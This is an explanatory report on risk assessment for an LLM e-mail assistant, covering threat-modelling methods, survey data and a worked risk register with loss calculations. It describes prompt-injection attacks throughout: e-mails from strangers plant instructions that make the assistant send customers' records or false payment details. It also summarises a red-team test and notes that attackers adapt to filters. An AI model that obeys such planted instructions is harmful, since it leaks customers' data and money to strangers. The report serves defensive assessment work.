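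The survey also found that the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% to 64% in a year. The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* found far less preparation: 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of these had security measures in place for its risks. The two results are compatible because the British survey includes very small firms and firms that had not yet adopted AI, and because having security measures is different from having a process for assessing tools. The British survey also found that 41% of small businesses had carried out any cyber security risk assessment, down from 48% a year earlier. Many small businesses therefore have no risk assessment in which someone would ask about AI.

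Security professionals worry mostly about their colleagues. Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026) reports on a survey of 209 security professionals that O'Reilly, a technical publisher, carried out in September 2026. Data leaking through commercial AI tools was a main concern for 49%, and prompt injection for 11%. Over half said that co-workers at least occasionally put sensitive data into unapproved AI tools. At companies with a comprehensive AI policy, 17% called this widespread, compared with 35% at companies with a basic one. The policy may explain the difference, but companies that write thorough policies may also be more careful in other ways.

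The 11% seems low given that practitioners ranked prompt injection first in OWASP's list. However, the OWASP ranking covered applications built on language models, whereas O'Reilly asked about AI risks in general, and many of its respondents may work for organisations that have built no such application. Zeltser (2026) suggests another explanation in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*. More than 300 security professionals were asked which AI assets worried them most, and they most often named agents' credentials and "runtime AI data", meaning the prompts, retrieved content and memory that an agent works from. Injected instructions arrive in this runtime data, so respondents may worry about the data without naming prompt injection as a risk.

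Both of these assets were also among the least likely to have dedicated security controls. Most respondents relied on the general security tools they already had. One in eight said that several leaders shared responsibility for AI security, with none mainly responsible, and the same share said their organisation had not yet assigned it. This is a reason for the mailbox company to name an owner for every entry in the register.

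The results of surveys about incidents depend on what respondents count as an incident. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* describes a survey of 1,042 people by Check Point, which sells security products. The 54% includes unauthorised use of AI tools by staff, which was the most common category, and phishing emails that criminals wrote with AI. Another 24% could not say whether they had had an incident. Teams that can't see how their organisation uses AI may also worry less about the risks. In a survey by the security company Heimdal, reported in ITPro's *IT teams are bullish on AI tools*, 56% of British respondents named data leakage as a concern, but only 27% of those in teams without this visibility did.

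Interviews give less impressive numbers but more usable detail. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports interviews with people who work in critical infrastructure. The incidents they mentioned most often involved staff uploading company material, including engineering drawings and submissions to regulators, to public AI tools. One organisation had found a large volume of such uploads in its logs. The mailbox company could search its own logs in the same way, and would learn more from that than from percentages reported elsewhere.

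*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which consolidates the views of 23 experts, reports that no standard exists for reporting security incidents involving AI agents. Until one does, survey researchers will have trouble combining different organisations' answers about these incidents.

### Six questions about every part of a system

Surveys can suggest which threats to look for, but an assessor still has to find where they could occur in a particular system. Threat modelling is a structured search of a system's design for ways it could be attacked. The usual starting point is STRIDE, a Microsoft method that *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls the de facto baseline.

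The analyst begins with a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. In the mailbox company's diagram, the customer is an external entity. The model, the search program and the two tools are processes. The customer database, the returns policy and the logs are data stores. The e-mails, retrieved passages, records and replies that pass between them are data flows, drawn as arrows. The analyst then goes through the elements one by one and asks six questions, one for each type of threat, skipping any that make no sense for that kind of element. The initials of the threats spell the method's name.

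These questions come from a time when programs kept instructions and data apart. An attacker can now hide an instruction to an AI assistant in an e-mail sent from a genuine address, without altering any stored record or breaking into any system. An experienced analyst may still identify this as elevation of privilege, because the attacker gains the use of the assistant's lookup tool. But the question about elevation of privilege gives no indication that ordinary text could make this possible.

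Researchers have tried two remedies. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools, and uses AI models to read the diagram and list the threats. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps six categories but gives each a new meaning. The table compares its versions with the original questions, as applied to the mailbox assistant.

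| Threat | Original question, applied to the assistant | Meaning in *STRIDE-AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can a stranger write from a forged customer address? | Someone imitates a trusted model's service to collect users' prompts |
| Tampering | Can someone change the stored returns policy? | Someone poisons the training data or the model |
| Repudiation | Can a customer deny having asked for a refund? | Nobody can trace an output to its source |
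| Information disclosure | Can a reply contain another customer's record? | Someone reconstructs training data by querying the model |
| Denial of service | Can a flood of e-mails stop the assistant? | Someone sends inputs that use up computing power |
| Elevation of privilege | Can a stranger get the lookup tool to fetch any record? | Someone gets past the model's guardrails |

The new meanings draw attention to attacks that the old questions barely suggest. But if the company used only the right-hand column, it would miss the forged address and the misdirected record, which matter more to it than a fake model service. Adding a category, as *ASTRIDE* does, keeps those threats in view but gives the company more questions to answer.

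### The same search for privacy

LINDDUN applies the procedure to privacy. Analysts again draw the data flows, but look for seven types of threat: linking pieces of information about a person; identifying the person; non-repudiation; detecting that the person is involved; data disclosure; unawareness and unintervenability (people do not know about the processing or cannot influence it); and non-compliance with rules.

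LINDDUN, the privacy method, can count a person's inability to deny an action as a threat, whereas STRIDE counts the ability to deny it as one. The mailbox company's logs prove who asked for a refund, but they also prove that a named customer wrote about an injury, which that customer may later want to deny. An analyst who used only STRIDE would tend to record the logs as a safeguard.

In *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) adapted LINDDUN to generative AI. They reviewed research on privacy attacks, and three researchers identified 127 threats by applying the ordinary method to a chatbot that answers employees' questions about holidays and company policy. From both sources, the team added nine specific threat characteristics, all within three of LINDDUN's seven categories, and 100 examples. One addition is fabrication, where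 a model invents a fact about a person and somebody treats it as true. For example, the mailbox assistant might wrongly tell a customer's insurer that the customer had misused a heater. People using STRIDE's questions would be unlikely to find this threat, because it involves no data leak and requires no attacker.

The team then tried the extended method on a more complicated, multi-agent assistant. It listed 98 threats, nine of which depended on the new characteristics, and found no need to add more characteristics. Liao and colleagues take the low share as support for extending an existing method instead of inventing one. This seems right, although the team left out interactions without generative AI and those it had already analysed, so the 9% is not the share for a whole system. Two industry practitioners reviewed the results, but the people who designed the extension also ran the test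 and may have missed gaps in their own method.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much LINDDUN already covered. Savaliya and colleagues think it misses membership inference, and they add a separate catalogue of attacks on the model itself, including model inversion (reconstructing sensitive details from a model's outputs). Liao and colleagues place membership inference under detecting that a person is involved. Both can be right, because a category may be broad enough to include an attack that people don't think of until they see an example.

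### A trial on a company's e-mail system

Trials of threat-modelling methods on real systems are rare, though descriptions of the methods are common. A July 2026 study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues is especially relevant because the system studied resembles the mailbox assistant. A small or medium-sized company uses the system to process customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and to write market reports for those customers. A language model from an outside provider does part of this work. The system's data flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Asking all six STRIDE questions about each of these 46 elements would mean 276 questions.

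The team searched a database of publications in June 2025 and found 337 candidate papers. Titles and abstracts reduced these to 137, and reading the full texts left eight, half of which concerned older kinds of machine learning. The researchers wanted methods designed for generative AI and already tried in a case study. Only two passed, so they relaxed the second condition to obtain a third. They applied these three:

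- The AI-as-a-Service framework has lists of STRIDE threats for data, models, environments and processes.
- ADMIn has lists of attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool with diagram symbols for AI assets such as prompts. It draws on outside catalogues, including MITRE's ATLAS.

To keep the comparison manageable, the researchers analysed only four processes connected with generative AI and the data flowing in and out of them. They then compared the threats they found with the previous edition of OWASP's list for language model applications. Nine of the list's ten categories applied to the system.

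The researchers found threats of sensitive information disclosure, data or model poisoning, and unbounded consumption with all three methods. They found prompt injection with ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI but not with the AI-as-a-Service framework, even though the system reads e-mail from outsiders. They did not find supply chain weaknesses, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, improper output handling or misinformation with any method. They therefore found at most four of the nine categories with a single method. Two of the categories they missed, excessive agency and supply chain risks, are third and fourth in OWASP's 2026 ranking.

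Whether prompt injection is missing is partly a matter of judgement. The AI-as-a-Service framework includes evasion, which the researchers describe as manipulating outside inputs to change a model's behaviour or get around its intended logic, and somebody else might have counted that as prompt injection. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues assigned a category only where the match was clear, and they acknowledge that their interpretation may have affected the results. There is no such doubt about the supply chain, because none of the methods had suitable symbols or catalogue entries for it.

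Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods on seven criteria, such as whether the results were relevant and how much effort regular use would take. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every one. All three methods scored lowest on threats that arise from the way people work with the system. The developers considered prompt injection, data poisoning and information disclosure the most valuable findings, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". They wanted templates, a short training session and a link to their existing task-tracking software.

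These ratings are first impressions. The developers had not used any of the methods but had read a report on the results, including the comparison with OWASP's list. They may have rated ThreatFinderAI highly partly because the report showed it doing well, and they could only guess how much effort each method would take. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also warn that they studied a single system and that the methods are hard to compare because they work at different levels of detail.

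The trial also had no comparison group, such as a second team given the same diagram and OWASP's list but no method. That team would at least have read the words "excessive agency" and had to decide whether they applied. Until someone runs that comparison, it remains unproven that a full method is better than a careful reading of a good list.

### A before-and-after test of a chatbot

In their May 2026 paper on *STRIDE-AI* (not the older 2021 method of the same name), Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz identified threats to a chatbot and also tested it, changed it and tested it again. The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model, answered questions about a fictional company's products and took customers' e-mails into its context. Using the threat model, they identified instructions hidden in those e-mails as a likely attack.

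The researchers wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each one three times. Two reviewers counted an attack as successful if the model strayed from its task, disclosed its system prompt or produced forbidden content, so an attack could succeed without anyone stealing anything. After the researchers removed markup from the retrieved documents and put tags around outside text, the overall success rate fell from 80% to 15%, and the rate for instructions hidden in retrieved documents fell from 75% to 10%.

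The published percentages do not quite fit the design. Ten prompts run three times make 30 runs in each category, so the reported rates of 85%, 75% and 15% would be 25.5, 22.5 and 4.5 successful runs. The researchers may have rounded to the nearest 5%, or some runs may be missing. The drop is too large for rounding to explain, but it shows only that two simple defences worked against these prompts on one small model. The paper reports no attempt to get around the new tags, whereas the larger injection tests described earlier used persistent attackers.

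The method also scores each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, each rated from 1 to 5. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rated hidden instructions 4 × 5 = 20 before the changes and 2 × 5 = 10 afterwards, which moved the risk from critical to medium. The paper's text defines critical as 20 or above, but its chart caption defines it as above 20, which would exclude the first score. Likelihood is supposed to depend on the expertise and tools an attack requires, but the experiment measured success rates, and the paper has no rule for converting those into a number from 1 to 5. The scores therefore rest on one team's judgement. The researchers say that different assessors might disagree, and they plan a study with several. Multiplying such ratings also causes further problems when an organisation has to rank its risks.

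The researchers conclude that their threat model correctly predicted the danger of hidden instructions. This is weak evidence that their method can find risks, because they built it partly from OWASP's list, which already ranked prompt injection first, and then tested a chatbot that reads e-mail from strangers. A better test would use a system with a serious flaw that the method's designers did not know about.

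### What the catalogue and the diagram leave out

An analyst using a threat-modelling method asks questions based on its catalogue about the elements in its diagram, so both affect which threats the analyst considers. A rich catalogue is not enough to ensure broad coverage. ThreatFinderAI draws on large public collections of AI attacks, but using it in the trial revealed no threats in five of OWASP's categories. If a diagram has no symbol for a software library or a supplier, the analyst has nothing to attach a supply chain threat to.

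Excessive agency is easy to overlook for a similar reason. In the mailbox company's diagram, an arrow from the model to the mail tool shows that text passes between them, but not whether the tool accepts any recipient or only the address on file. The company could write each tool's permissions next to its symbol and ask what a stranger could do with them.

Catalogues of attacks also give little help in identifying harm that involves no attacker, such as misinformation or staff approving replies without reading them. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want future methods to show where a faulty output could spread and who is responsible for checking it. The company can already do some of this by adding to its diagram the people who read, approve and act on the assistant's replies.

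Applying a second method helps only if its catalogue comes from a different source. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI led to the same four categories, so a company that used both would repeat much of the work. STRIDE and LINDDUN differ more and treat logs in opposite ways. A review of the mailbox assistant could reasonably combine the original STRIDE questions, LINDDUN's questions about customer data, and OWASP's list for agents read line by line against the diagram. The register should also name the edition of each catalogue, so that next year's reviewer can tell which questions were missing from it.

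## A risk assessment of one AI assistant, worked through

The company with the mailbox can now assess its own assistant. Suppose it starts from the original design, in which the lookup tool returns any customer's record and the mail tool sends email to any address without staff approval. Suppose it has also fine-tuned the provider's model on old correspondence. All figures about the company are invented, and a real company would have to use its own.

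### Scope, permitted uses and assets

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends assessing a model together with its application and the system's authority, because two systems built on the same model can have very different security profiles. It describes a deployment by six elements: the model, how the application assembles the context, the data sources, the tools, the delegated authority, and human oversight. The company can write a line on each. For example, it would note under authority that the assistant may promise refunds of up to €100, and under oversight that nobody reads the replies before they go out.

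The company then writes down the permitted uses, which serve the same purpose as Khlaaf's operating conditions. The assistant may answer questions about orders, returns and product manuals. It may not diagnose faults in gas or electrical appliances, and must pass such questions to staff. Without this rule, nobody could say whether the assistant had failed when it confidently diagnosed a faulty heater.

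An assessment can easily miss AI features in other software. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft, point out that existing systems increasingly contain AI, which makes it hard to keep an inventory current. The company's mail program, for example, may have its own summarising function that reads the same e-mails from strangers.

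For AI used in cyber defence, the draft recommends an inventory of models, interfaces, access keys, agents and data, along with their connections and permissions. The same list suits the mailbox, for which the company identifies nine assets: customer records, the letters used for fine-tuning, the logs, the returns policy and manuals, the company's payment details, the system prompt, the keys to the provider's service, the ability to send mail, and the mailbox service itself.

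For each asset, the assessor asks how it could lose confidentiality, integrity or availability, which makes 27 questions. Many of the answers are unimportant. For example, the company prints its payment details on every invoice, so their confidentiality does not matter, but their integrity matters a great deal. The 27 questions all concern damage to an asset, so the assessor also asks how the assistant could harm somebody while every asset is intact. One way is by giving wrong advice about a heater.

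### Causes, paths and evidence

The assessor next names who or what could cause each loss; the cause need not be a person. According to Megas and colleagues, AI systems may produce unexpected output when they receive input unlike their training data. NIST regards confident falsehoods as a natural result of how generative models work, because the models approximate the statistical patterns of their training data.

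The assessment also has to document the path from cause to consequence. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) divides each attack on a healthcare assistant into preconditions, execution and impact. In one example, an attacker has to gain control of what reaches the model, perhaps by intercepting a user's connection, before a prompt injection can expose patients' records. The paper then sorts defences by the part of the path they affect. Some make the system harder to reach, some make it harder to exploit, and some limit the damage.

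An attacker can meet the precondition for the mailbox with no effort, because the company wants strangers to write to it. Stronger passwords would not help against a planted instruction, so the company has to rely on the other two types of defence. Nagaraja and Bahsi analysed a representative design, and where no known vulnerability matched an attack on the language model, they had to assume how easy the attack would be to carry out. The division into steps is therefore more useful to the company than their scores.

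Each entry should also state what kind of evidence supports it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes experiments, historical records and expert judgement. The paper concerns catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but the distinction also applies to an assistant with access to a mailbox.

Finally, each entry needs an owner, preferably someone with the power to change the thing that could fail. The finished register has eight entries.

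| No. | What could happen | Property lost | Possible causes | Evidence | Estimate (invented) | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A planted instruction makes the assistant e-mail other customers' records to a stranger | Confidentiality | A stranger | Many experiments; EchoLeak, a flaw with no known victim | 2.2 times a year, €20,000 each | Head of software |
| 2 | A customer receives false payment details and pays into the wrong account | Integrity | A stranger, a dishonest employee, an outdated document, a model error | Experiments on injection; judgement for the rest | Scenario: €2,000 per customer | Head of finance |
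| 3 | The model recites passages from old letters | Confidentiality | A stranger who extracts them, or nobody | Experiments on other models | Unknown until the company tests its own model | Data protection officer |
| 4 | Somebody copies the fine-tuned model | Confidentiality | An intruder or insider at the provider; somebody who queries the model | Experiments; disputed accusations of distillation | Scenario | Purchasing manager |
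| 5 | The provider has an outage and e-mails go unanswered | Availability | Nobody, or an attacker | The provider's outage record | 3 to 30 hours a year | Head of customer service |
| 6 | An intruder reads e-mails stored by the provider | Confidentiality | An intruder | One confirmed entry into a provider's business systems, which did not reach conversations | Scenario | Purchasing manager |
| 7 | The assistant gives wrong advice about a heater and a customer gets hurt | None of the three | Usually nobody | Models' known tendency to state falsehoods | Errors in a sample of replies | Product safety manager |
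| 8 | The assistant attaches the wrong customer's record to an ordinary reply | Confidentiality | Nobody | The company's own logs | 73 times a year, €500 each | Head of software |

Entry 7 needs a large sample. If staff check 1,000 replies and find no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be around 0.3%, because at that rate about one in twenty samples of that size would contain none. At 20,000 replies a day, that would be 60 dangerous replies a day. The company also needs a baseline. NIST observes, in discussing unequal treatment, that harm presumes a baseline that the AI system makes worse. Here the natural baseline is the error rate of the staff who used to answer the mail.

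### An estimate for planted instructions

Entry 1 is the easiest security entry to put into numbers. Suppose that strangers mount 12 campaigns a year, that each campaign consists of ten e-mails, and that each e-mail has an independent 2% chance of success. By the formula for repeated attempts, the number of successful campaigns a year is

12 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) = 12 × 0.183 = 2.2

The calculation follows the pattern of Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jackson and colleagues call the most mature attempt to apply an insurer's style of calculation to cyber risk. FAIR divides risk into threat frequency, the system's vulnerability to those threats, and the size of the loss. Here the threat frequency is 12 and the vulnerability is 18.3%. If a successful campaign exposes 40 records before anybody notices, and each record costs €500, the loss is €20,000.

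The company could buy a better filter that lowers the chance per e-mail to 0.2%. It would then expect 0.24 successful campaigns a year, or roughly one every four years.

Alternatively, it could remove the assistant's permission to send certain mail unchecked. The mail tool would hold a reply for approval whenever the assistant had looked up a record that did not belong to the recipient. The model would still follow a stranger's instruction in 2.2 campaigns a year, but the usual result would be a draft in a queue. Suppose staff stop 95% of these campaigns at the first draft, and investigating each one costs €300. In the other 5%, all 40 records get out. The average cost of a successful injection is then

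0.95 × €300 + 0.05 × €20,000 = €1,285

The table compares the designs, first with ten e-mails per campaign and then with 100. The number of successful injection campaigns is in brackets.

| Design | Success per e-mail | Cost per success | Yearly loss, 10 e-mails | Yearly loss, 100 e-mails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | €20,000 | €43,900 (2.2) | €208,200 (10.4) |
| Better filter | 0.2% | €20,000 | €4,800 (0.24) | €43,500 (2.2) |
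| Replies held | 2% | €1,285 | €2,800 (2.2) | €13,400 (10.4) |
| Both | 0.2% | €1,285 | €300 (0.24) | €2,800 (2.2) |

An attacker who sends ten times as many e-mails cancels almost the whole benefit of the filter, and one who learns from failures needs far fewer e-mails to do the same. If the first five e-mails in each campaign each have a 0.2% chance of succeeding, and the next five each have a 5% chance because the attacker has found a weakness in the filter, the company should expect 2.8 successful campaigns a year, more than it had without the better filter. These adapted rates are guesses, and only a test against the company's own assistant could replace them with measurements.

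Attackers can also adapt to the staff, for example by giving a plausible reason for needing someone else's record. If staff then stopped only half the campaigns, the average cost of a success would rise to €10,150, and the yearly loss with ten e-mails per campaign would rise to €22,300. The rule that holds the reply would still work because it is part of the mail tool's code.

Checking replies also costs money. If the rule holds 400 replies a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, checking takes about 1,200 hours a year, or €30,400 at €25 an hour. For entry 1 alone, checking is worth that cost with the original filter, where it saves €41,100, but not with the better one, where it saves about €4,500.

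But the same check also catches records attached by accident (entry 8), which cost the company €36,500 a year. If staff notice 95% of those mistakes too, the company saves another €34,700. The check then pays for itself with either filter, though a security team that considered only attacks might have rejected it.

### Why multiplied scores mislead

Many organisations would skip these calculations, rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and multiply the two. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that such ratings only put things in order. A likelihood of 4 is higher than a likelihood of 2, but not necessarily twice as high, so multiplying the ratings isn't meaningful.

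The resulting mistakes can be large. Suppose each step on either scale represents a fivefold increase. The company rates the copying of its fine-tuned model 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and an outage 2 for likelihood and 3 for impact. The products are 5 and 6, so the outage ranks as the greater risk. Yet copying is one fifth as likely and would do 25 times as much damage, so its expected loss is five times that of the outage.

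Adding the ratings would put these two risks in the right order, because on this scale they behave like exponents:

5ᵃ × 5ᵇ = 5ᵃ⁺ᵇ

But this works only if both scales rise by the same factor at every step, and many companies never define their steps at all.

Krisper gives a similar example using a table from a US military standard. A leak of ten pounds of fuel once a week gets a high rating. A leak of one ounce five times an hour gets a medium rating, even though it adds up to 52.5 pounds a week.

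Ratings also don't distinguish between losses within a band. If every loss above €10,000 has an impact of 5, a loss of €20,000 gets the same rating as one of €20 million. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calculates that a typical table of likelihood and severity ratings can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. If frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on such a table can be worse than random. The company's register fits this pattern to some extent, since misdirected records are frequent and cause small losses, while theft of the model would be rare and cause a large one.

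Changes in risk are just as hard to see in the scores. In Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's chatbot test, the attack success rate fell by more than four fifths, but the score only halved. Near the edge of a band, a small change in risk can change the score a lot. If the company rates anything that happens at least once a year as 4 and anything rarer as 2, a drop from 1.1 events a year to 0.9 halves the score.

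According to *AI Harmonics* (2025), researchers in cyber and operational risk have shown that ordered ratings can produce reproducible priorities when data are scarce. This is an advantage for a small company, but two assessors can arrive at the same wrong order. Setting priorities also doesn't require multiplying ratings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* names five factors for setting priorities (exposure, ease of attack, impact, maturity of the defences, and whether the organisation could later reconstruct what happened) but prescribes no formula for combining them, so an assessor can discuss an entry under each heading.

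A company that keeps its risk matrix can at least label it more clearly. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments in which 2,699 people answered questions about hypothetical floods. Matrices did not always convey the information better than text. When the steps in a matrix were unequal, labels that grew in proportion to the risk, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, helped people understand it. The experiments tested whether people understood the ratings, not whether the ratings were right.

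### When ranges or scenarios serve better

Krisper proposes estimating real quantities as ranges instead. Krisper's research group develops a tool for doing this, so it has an interest in recommending the approach. The approach does avoid the arithmetic problems, but it does not supply missing data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that quantitative methods are only as valid as their assumptions, and the company's estimate of 12 campaigns a year is as much a guess as a likelihood rating of 4.

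However, a number is easier to correct. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that a forecast containing a word such as "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. After a year, the company can count the campaigns in its logs and find that there were 30.

Suppose the company believes that there could be anywhere from 2 to 50 campaigns a year, with 5 to 100 e-mails each and a 0.1% to 5% chance of success per e-mail. If all three are at their lowest, it should expect one successful campaign in a hundred years. If all three are at their highest, it should expect almost one a week. This range looks useless, but changing one input at a time tells the company where to look for better data:

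| Input varied | Successful campaigns a year | Ratio of highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns, 2 to 50 | 0.37 to 9.1 | 25 |
| E-mails per campaign, 5 to 100 | 1.2 to 10.4 | 9 |
| Success per e-mail, 0.1% to 5% | 0.12 to 4.8 | 40 |

The success rate contributes most to the uncertainty, and it is also the input the company can measure by testing its own assistant. A computer can then draw values from all three ranges thousands of times and count how often the yearly loss exceeds a given amount, which is called Monte Carlo simulation.

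Managers can compare such a result, or even that of the simple calculation with fixed inputs, with the loss they are willing to bear. In the simple calculation, the original design has a 38% chance of three or more successful campaigns in a year, and so of losing at least €60,000. If the managers accept no more than a 10% chance of losing €50,000, this design is unacceptable. The better filter reduces the chance of three or more successes to about 0.2%, provided that attackers do not adapt.

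Jackson and colleagues add that most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. For entry 1, skilled attackers probably send both more e-mails and better ones. Suppose that six of the 12 campaigns consist of two e-mails, each with a 0.5% chance of success, and the other six consist of 18 e-mails, each with a 3.5% chance. The averages across campaigns are still ten e-mails and 2%, but the expected number of successful campaigns rises from 2.2 to 2.9.

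For entry 4, the company has nothing to count, so a range for its frequency would have little basis. It is more useful to describe a scenario in which an intruder gets into the provider's storage, copies the fine-tuned model and extracts customers' letters from it. The company can then ask who has access to the model file, how many letters were used in the training and what it would cost to notify those customers. This fits Ladkin's view that an assessor should look at severity and the remaining barriers. The scenario may also show that the company could have removed names and addresses before fine-tuning.

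Companies often need both methods. Jackson and colleagues warn that when different people write the scenarios and make the estimates, the available data tend to determine which risks get numbers. Outages in this register are easy to count, unlike stolen letters, but that doesn't justify spending more on preventing outages.

### Three layouts for the same entries

The company can arrange its eight entries in several ways. It could use a security heading for deliberate attacks and a safety heading for harm to customers. It could list harms, such as the exposure of personal data, and put attacks among the causes of each. Or it could keep a security register of events and a separate register of harms, and link their entries.

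| Entry | Separate security heading | Security as a cause of each harm | Two linked registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planted instruction | Twice | Once under each harm it can cause | One event, linked to several harms |
| 2. False payment details | Twice if there is an attacker, otherwise once | Once, with all its causes | Once in each |
| 3. Recited letters | Twice if somebody extracts them, otherwise once | Once | Once in each |
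| 4. Copied model | Twice for the letters, once for the copied skill | Once for the letters; copied skill lost | Once in each for the letters; copied skill under security only |
| 5. Outage | Lost if nobody caused it and nobody gets hurt | Once, if unanswered mail counts as a harm | Once in each, if the security register includes accidents |
| 6. Breach at the provider | Twice | Once | Once in each |
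| 7. Wrong advice | Once, under safety | Once | Harm register only |
| 8. Misdirected record | Once, under safety | Once, beside entries 1, 3 and 6 | Once in each, if the security register includes accidents |

A separate security heading helps specialists find the attacks but makes totals unreliable. If the company counts entry 1 under both headings, the entry's expected loss of €43,900 becomes €87,800. NIST's suggested grouping could lead to triple counting, because it puts data privacy in all three of its groups. The security team, meanwhile, may never see the misdirected record, even though the team's check on outgoing mail would prevent most such cases.

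Grouping causes under harms puts the misdirected record and the planted instruction together, which makes the benefit of that check visible. But a planted instruction can expose data, cost a customer money or produce dangerous advice, so it appears under several harms. Anyone who adds up the frequencies will then count the same campaign more than once. The list can also leave out the company's own losses. If a competitor copies the model's skill, which the company paid to train, no customer is harmed, so the list needs a heading for harm to the company.

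False payment details are a good test of the layouts. Suppose a stranger's e-mail makes the assistant send the stranger's account number to a customer who is waiting for a repair. The cause is an attack on the integrity of the company's messages. As a consequence, the customer loses €2,000 and perhaps goes without heating because the repair never happens. Khlaaf's definition of safety covers both losses. With separate headings, the security team might estimate how often this happens and the finance team how much it costs, without either team seeing how the attack leads to the losses.

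The assessor would list four possible causes of the harm "customer pays into the wrong account": the planted instruction, an outdated document, a dishonest employee and a number the model made up. It helps with all four if the mail tool takes the account number from a protected record and holds any reply that contains a different one. Someone who considered only the attack might have bought another injection filter, which would do nothing about the outdated document.

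In linked registers, the planted instruction would be one entry with links to several harms, so the company could change the likelihood of that instruction in one place. Large organisations may already have something similar. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) explains the value of passing measures of risk from individual systems up to the whole enterprise, and NIST (2025) describes in a companion report how entries in cybersecurity registers can feed an enterprise register. The links need upkeep, however. If the software team gives the assistant a new tool and updates only the security register, the harms that the tool makes possible will be missing from the other register.

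A second register is probably not worth the work for one assistant with eight entries. The company should group causes under harms, add a heading for its own losses, and number each shared cause so that nobody counts it twice. A bank with separate security and customer protection departments would have more reason to link two registers.

### The list for a model developer

The provider's register would be quite different, because the provider holds the weights. The company with the mailbox can replace a stolen access key within minutes, but the provider cannot recall stolen weights or disable the copy. Its register therefore needs a separate entry for each way the weights could get out: through an intruder, an employee, a supplier's software, or a model under test that obtains login credentials. It should also cover distillation, tampering with training data, and the theft of versions that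 customers have fine-tuned.

The developer also has to consider people who have never used its products, because someone with a stolen model might use it to attack other organisations. Jackson and colleagues summarise California's law on frontier models as requiring developers to assess risks that could contribute to events causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A mailbox assistant is unlikely to need an entry for this kind of risk. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should use the "state of the art" in modelling these risks, but according to Jackson and colleagues, experts have not agreed on what that is.

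However, the developer knows less about entries 1, 2 and 8, which depend on the tools and permissions each customer has set up. A small risk for one customer can still be a large one for the developer. If 5,000 companies each expect 0.24 successful campaigns a year, the total is about 1,200 a year. These would probably come in clusters because the assistants share a model.

### When to repeat the assessment

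The company should do a new assessment before any new tool, permission or data source goes live. If the assistant becomes able to change a customer's address, entry 1 needs a new path and perhaps a larger loss. A change in who reads the replies is a less obvious reason to reassess. If the company moves its reviewers to other work and checks only one held reply in ten, the estimate of €1,285 per success no longer applies.

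The provider can also change the model. Megas and colleagues warn that even small changes to an AI system may introduce unforeseeable risks, and that sometimes the only way to learn a change's effects is to make it and test the result. The company should therefore record which version it uses and test each new version on a fixed set of e-mails before it handles customers' mail. It should also read any new terms of service, since the provider may have changed how long it stores e-mails or whether it trains on them.

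Events outside the company can also trigger a review, such as a new edition of OWASP's list that contains a risk the company has never considered, or an incident at another firm involving the same combination of tools. Even if nothing seems to have changed, the company should review the likelihoods at least once a year, because attackers' tools are improving quickly.

The company's own logs can also trigger a reassessment. Suppose it has installed the better filter and expects 0.24 successful campaigns a year, but finds two in the first three months. If the estimate were right and attackers ran three campaigns in that time, the chance of two or more succeeding would be about one in 860. The company should assume that the estimate is wrong, find out whether attackers have learned to get past the filter, and reassess entry 1 without waiting for the annual review.
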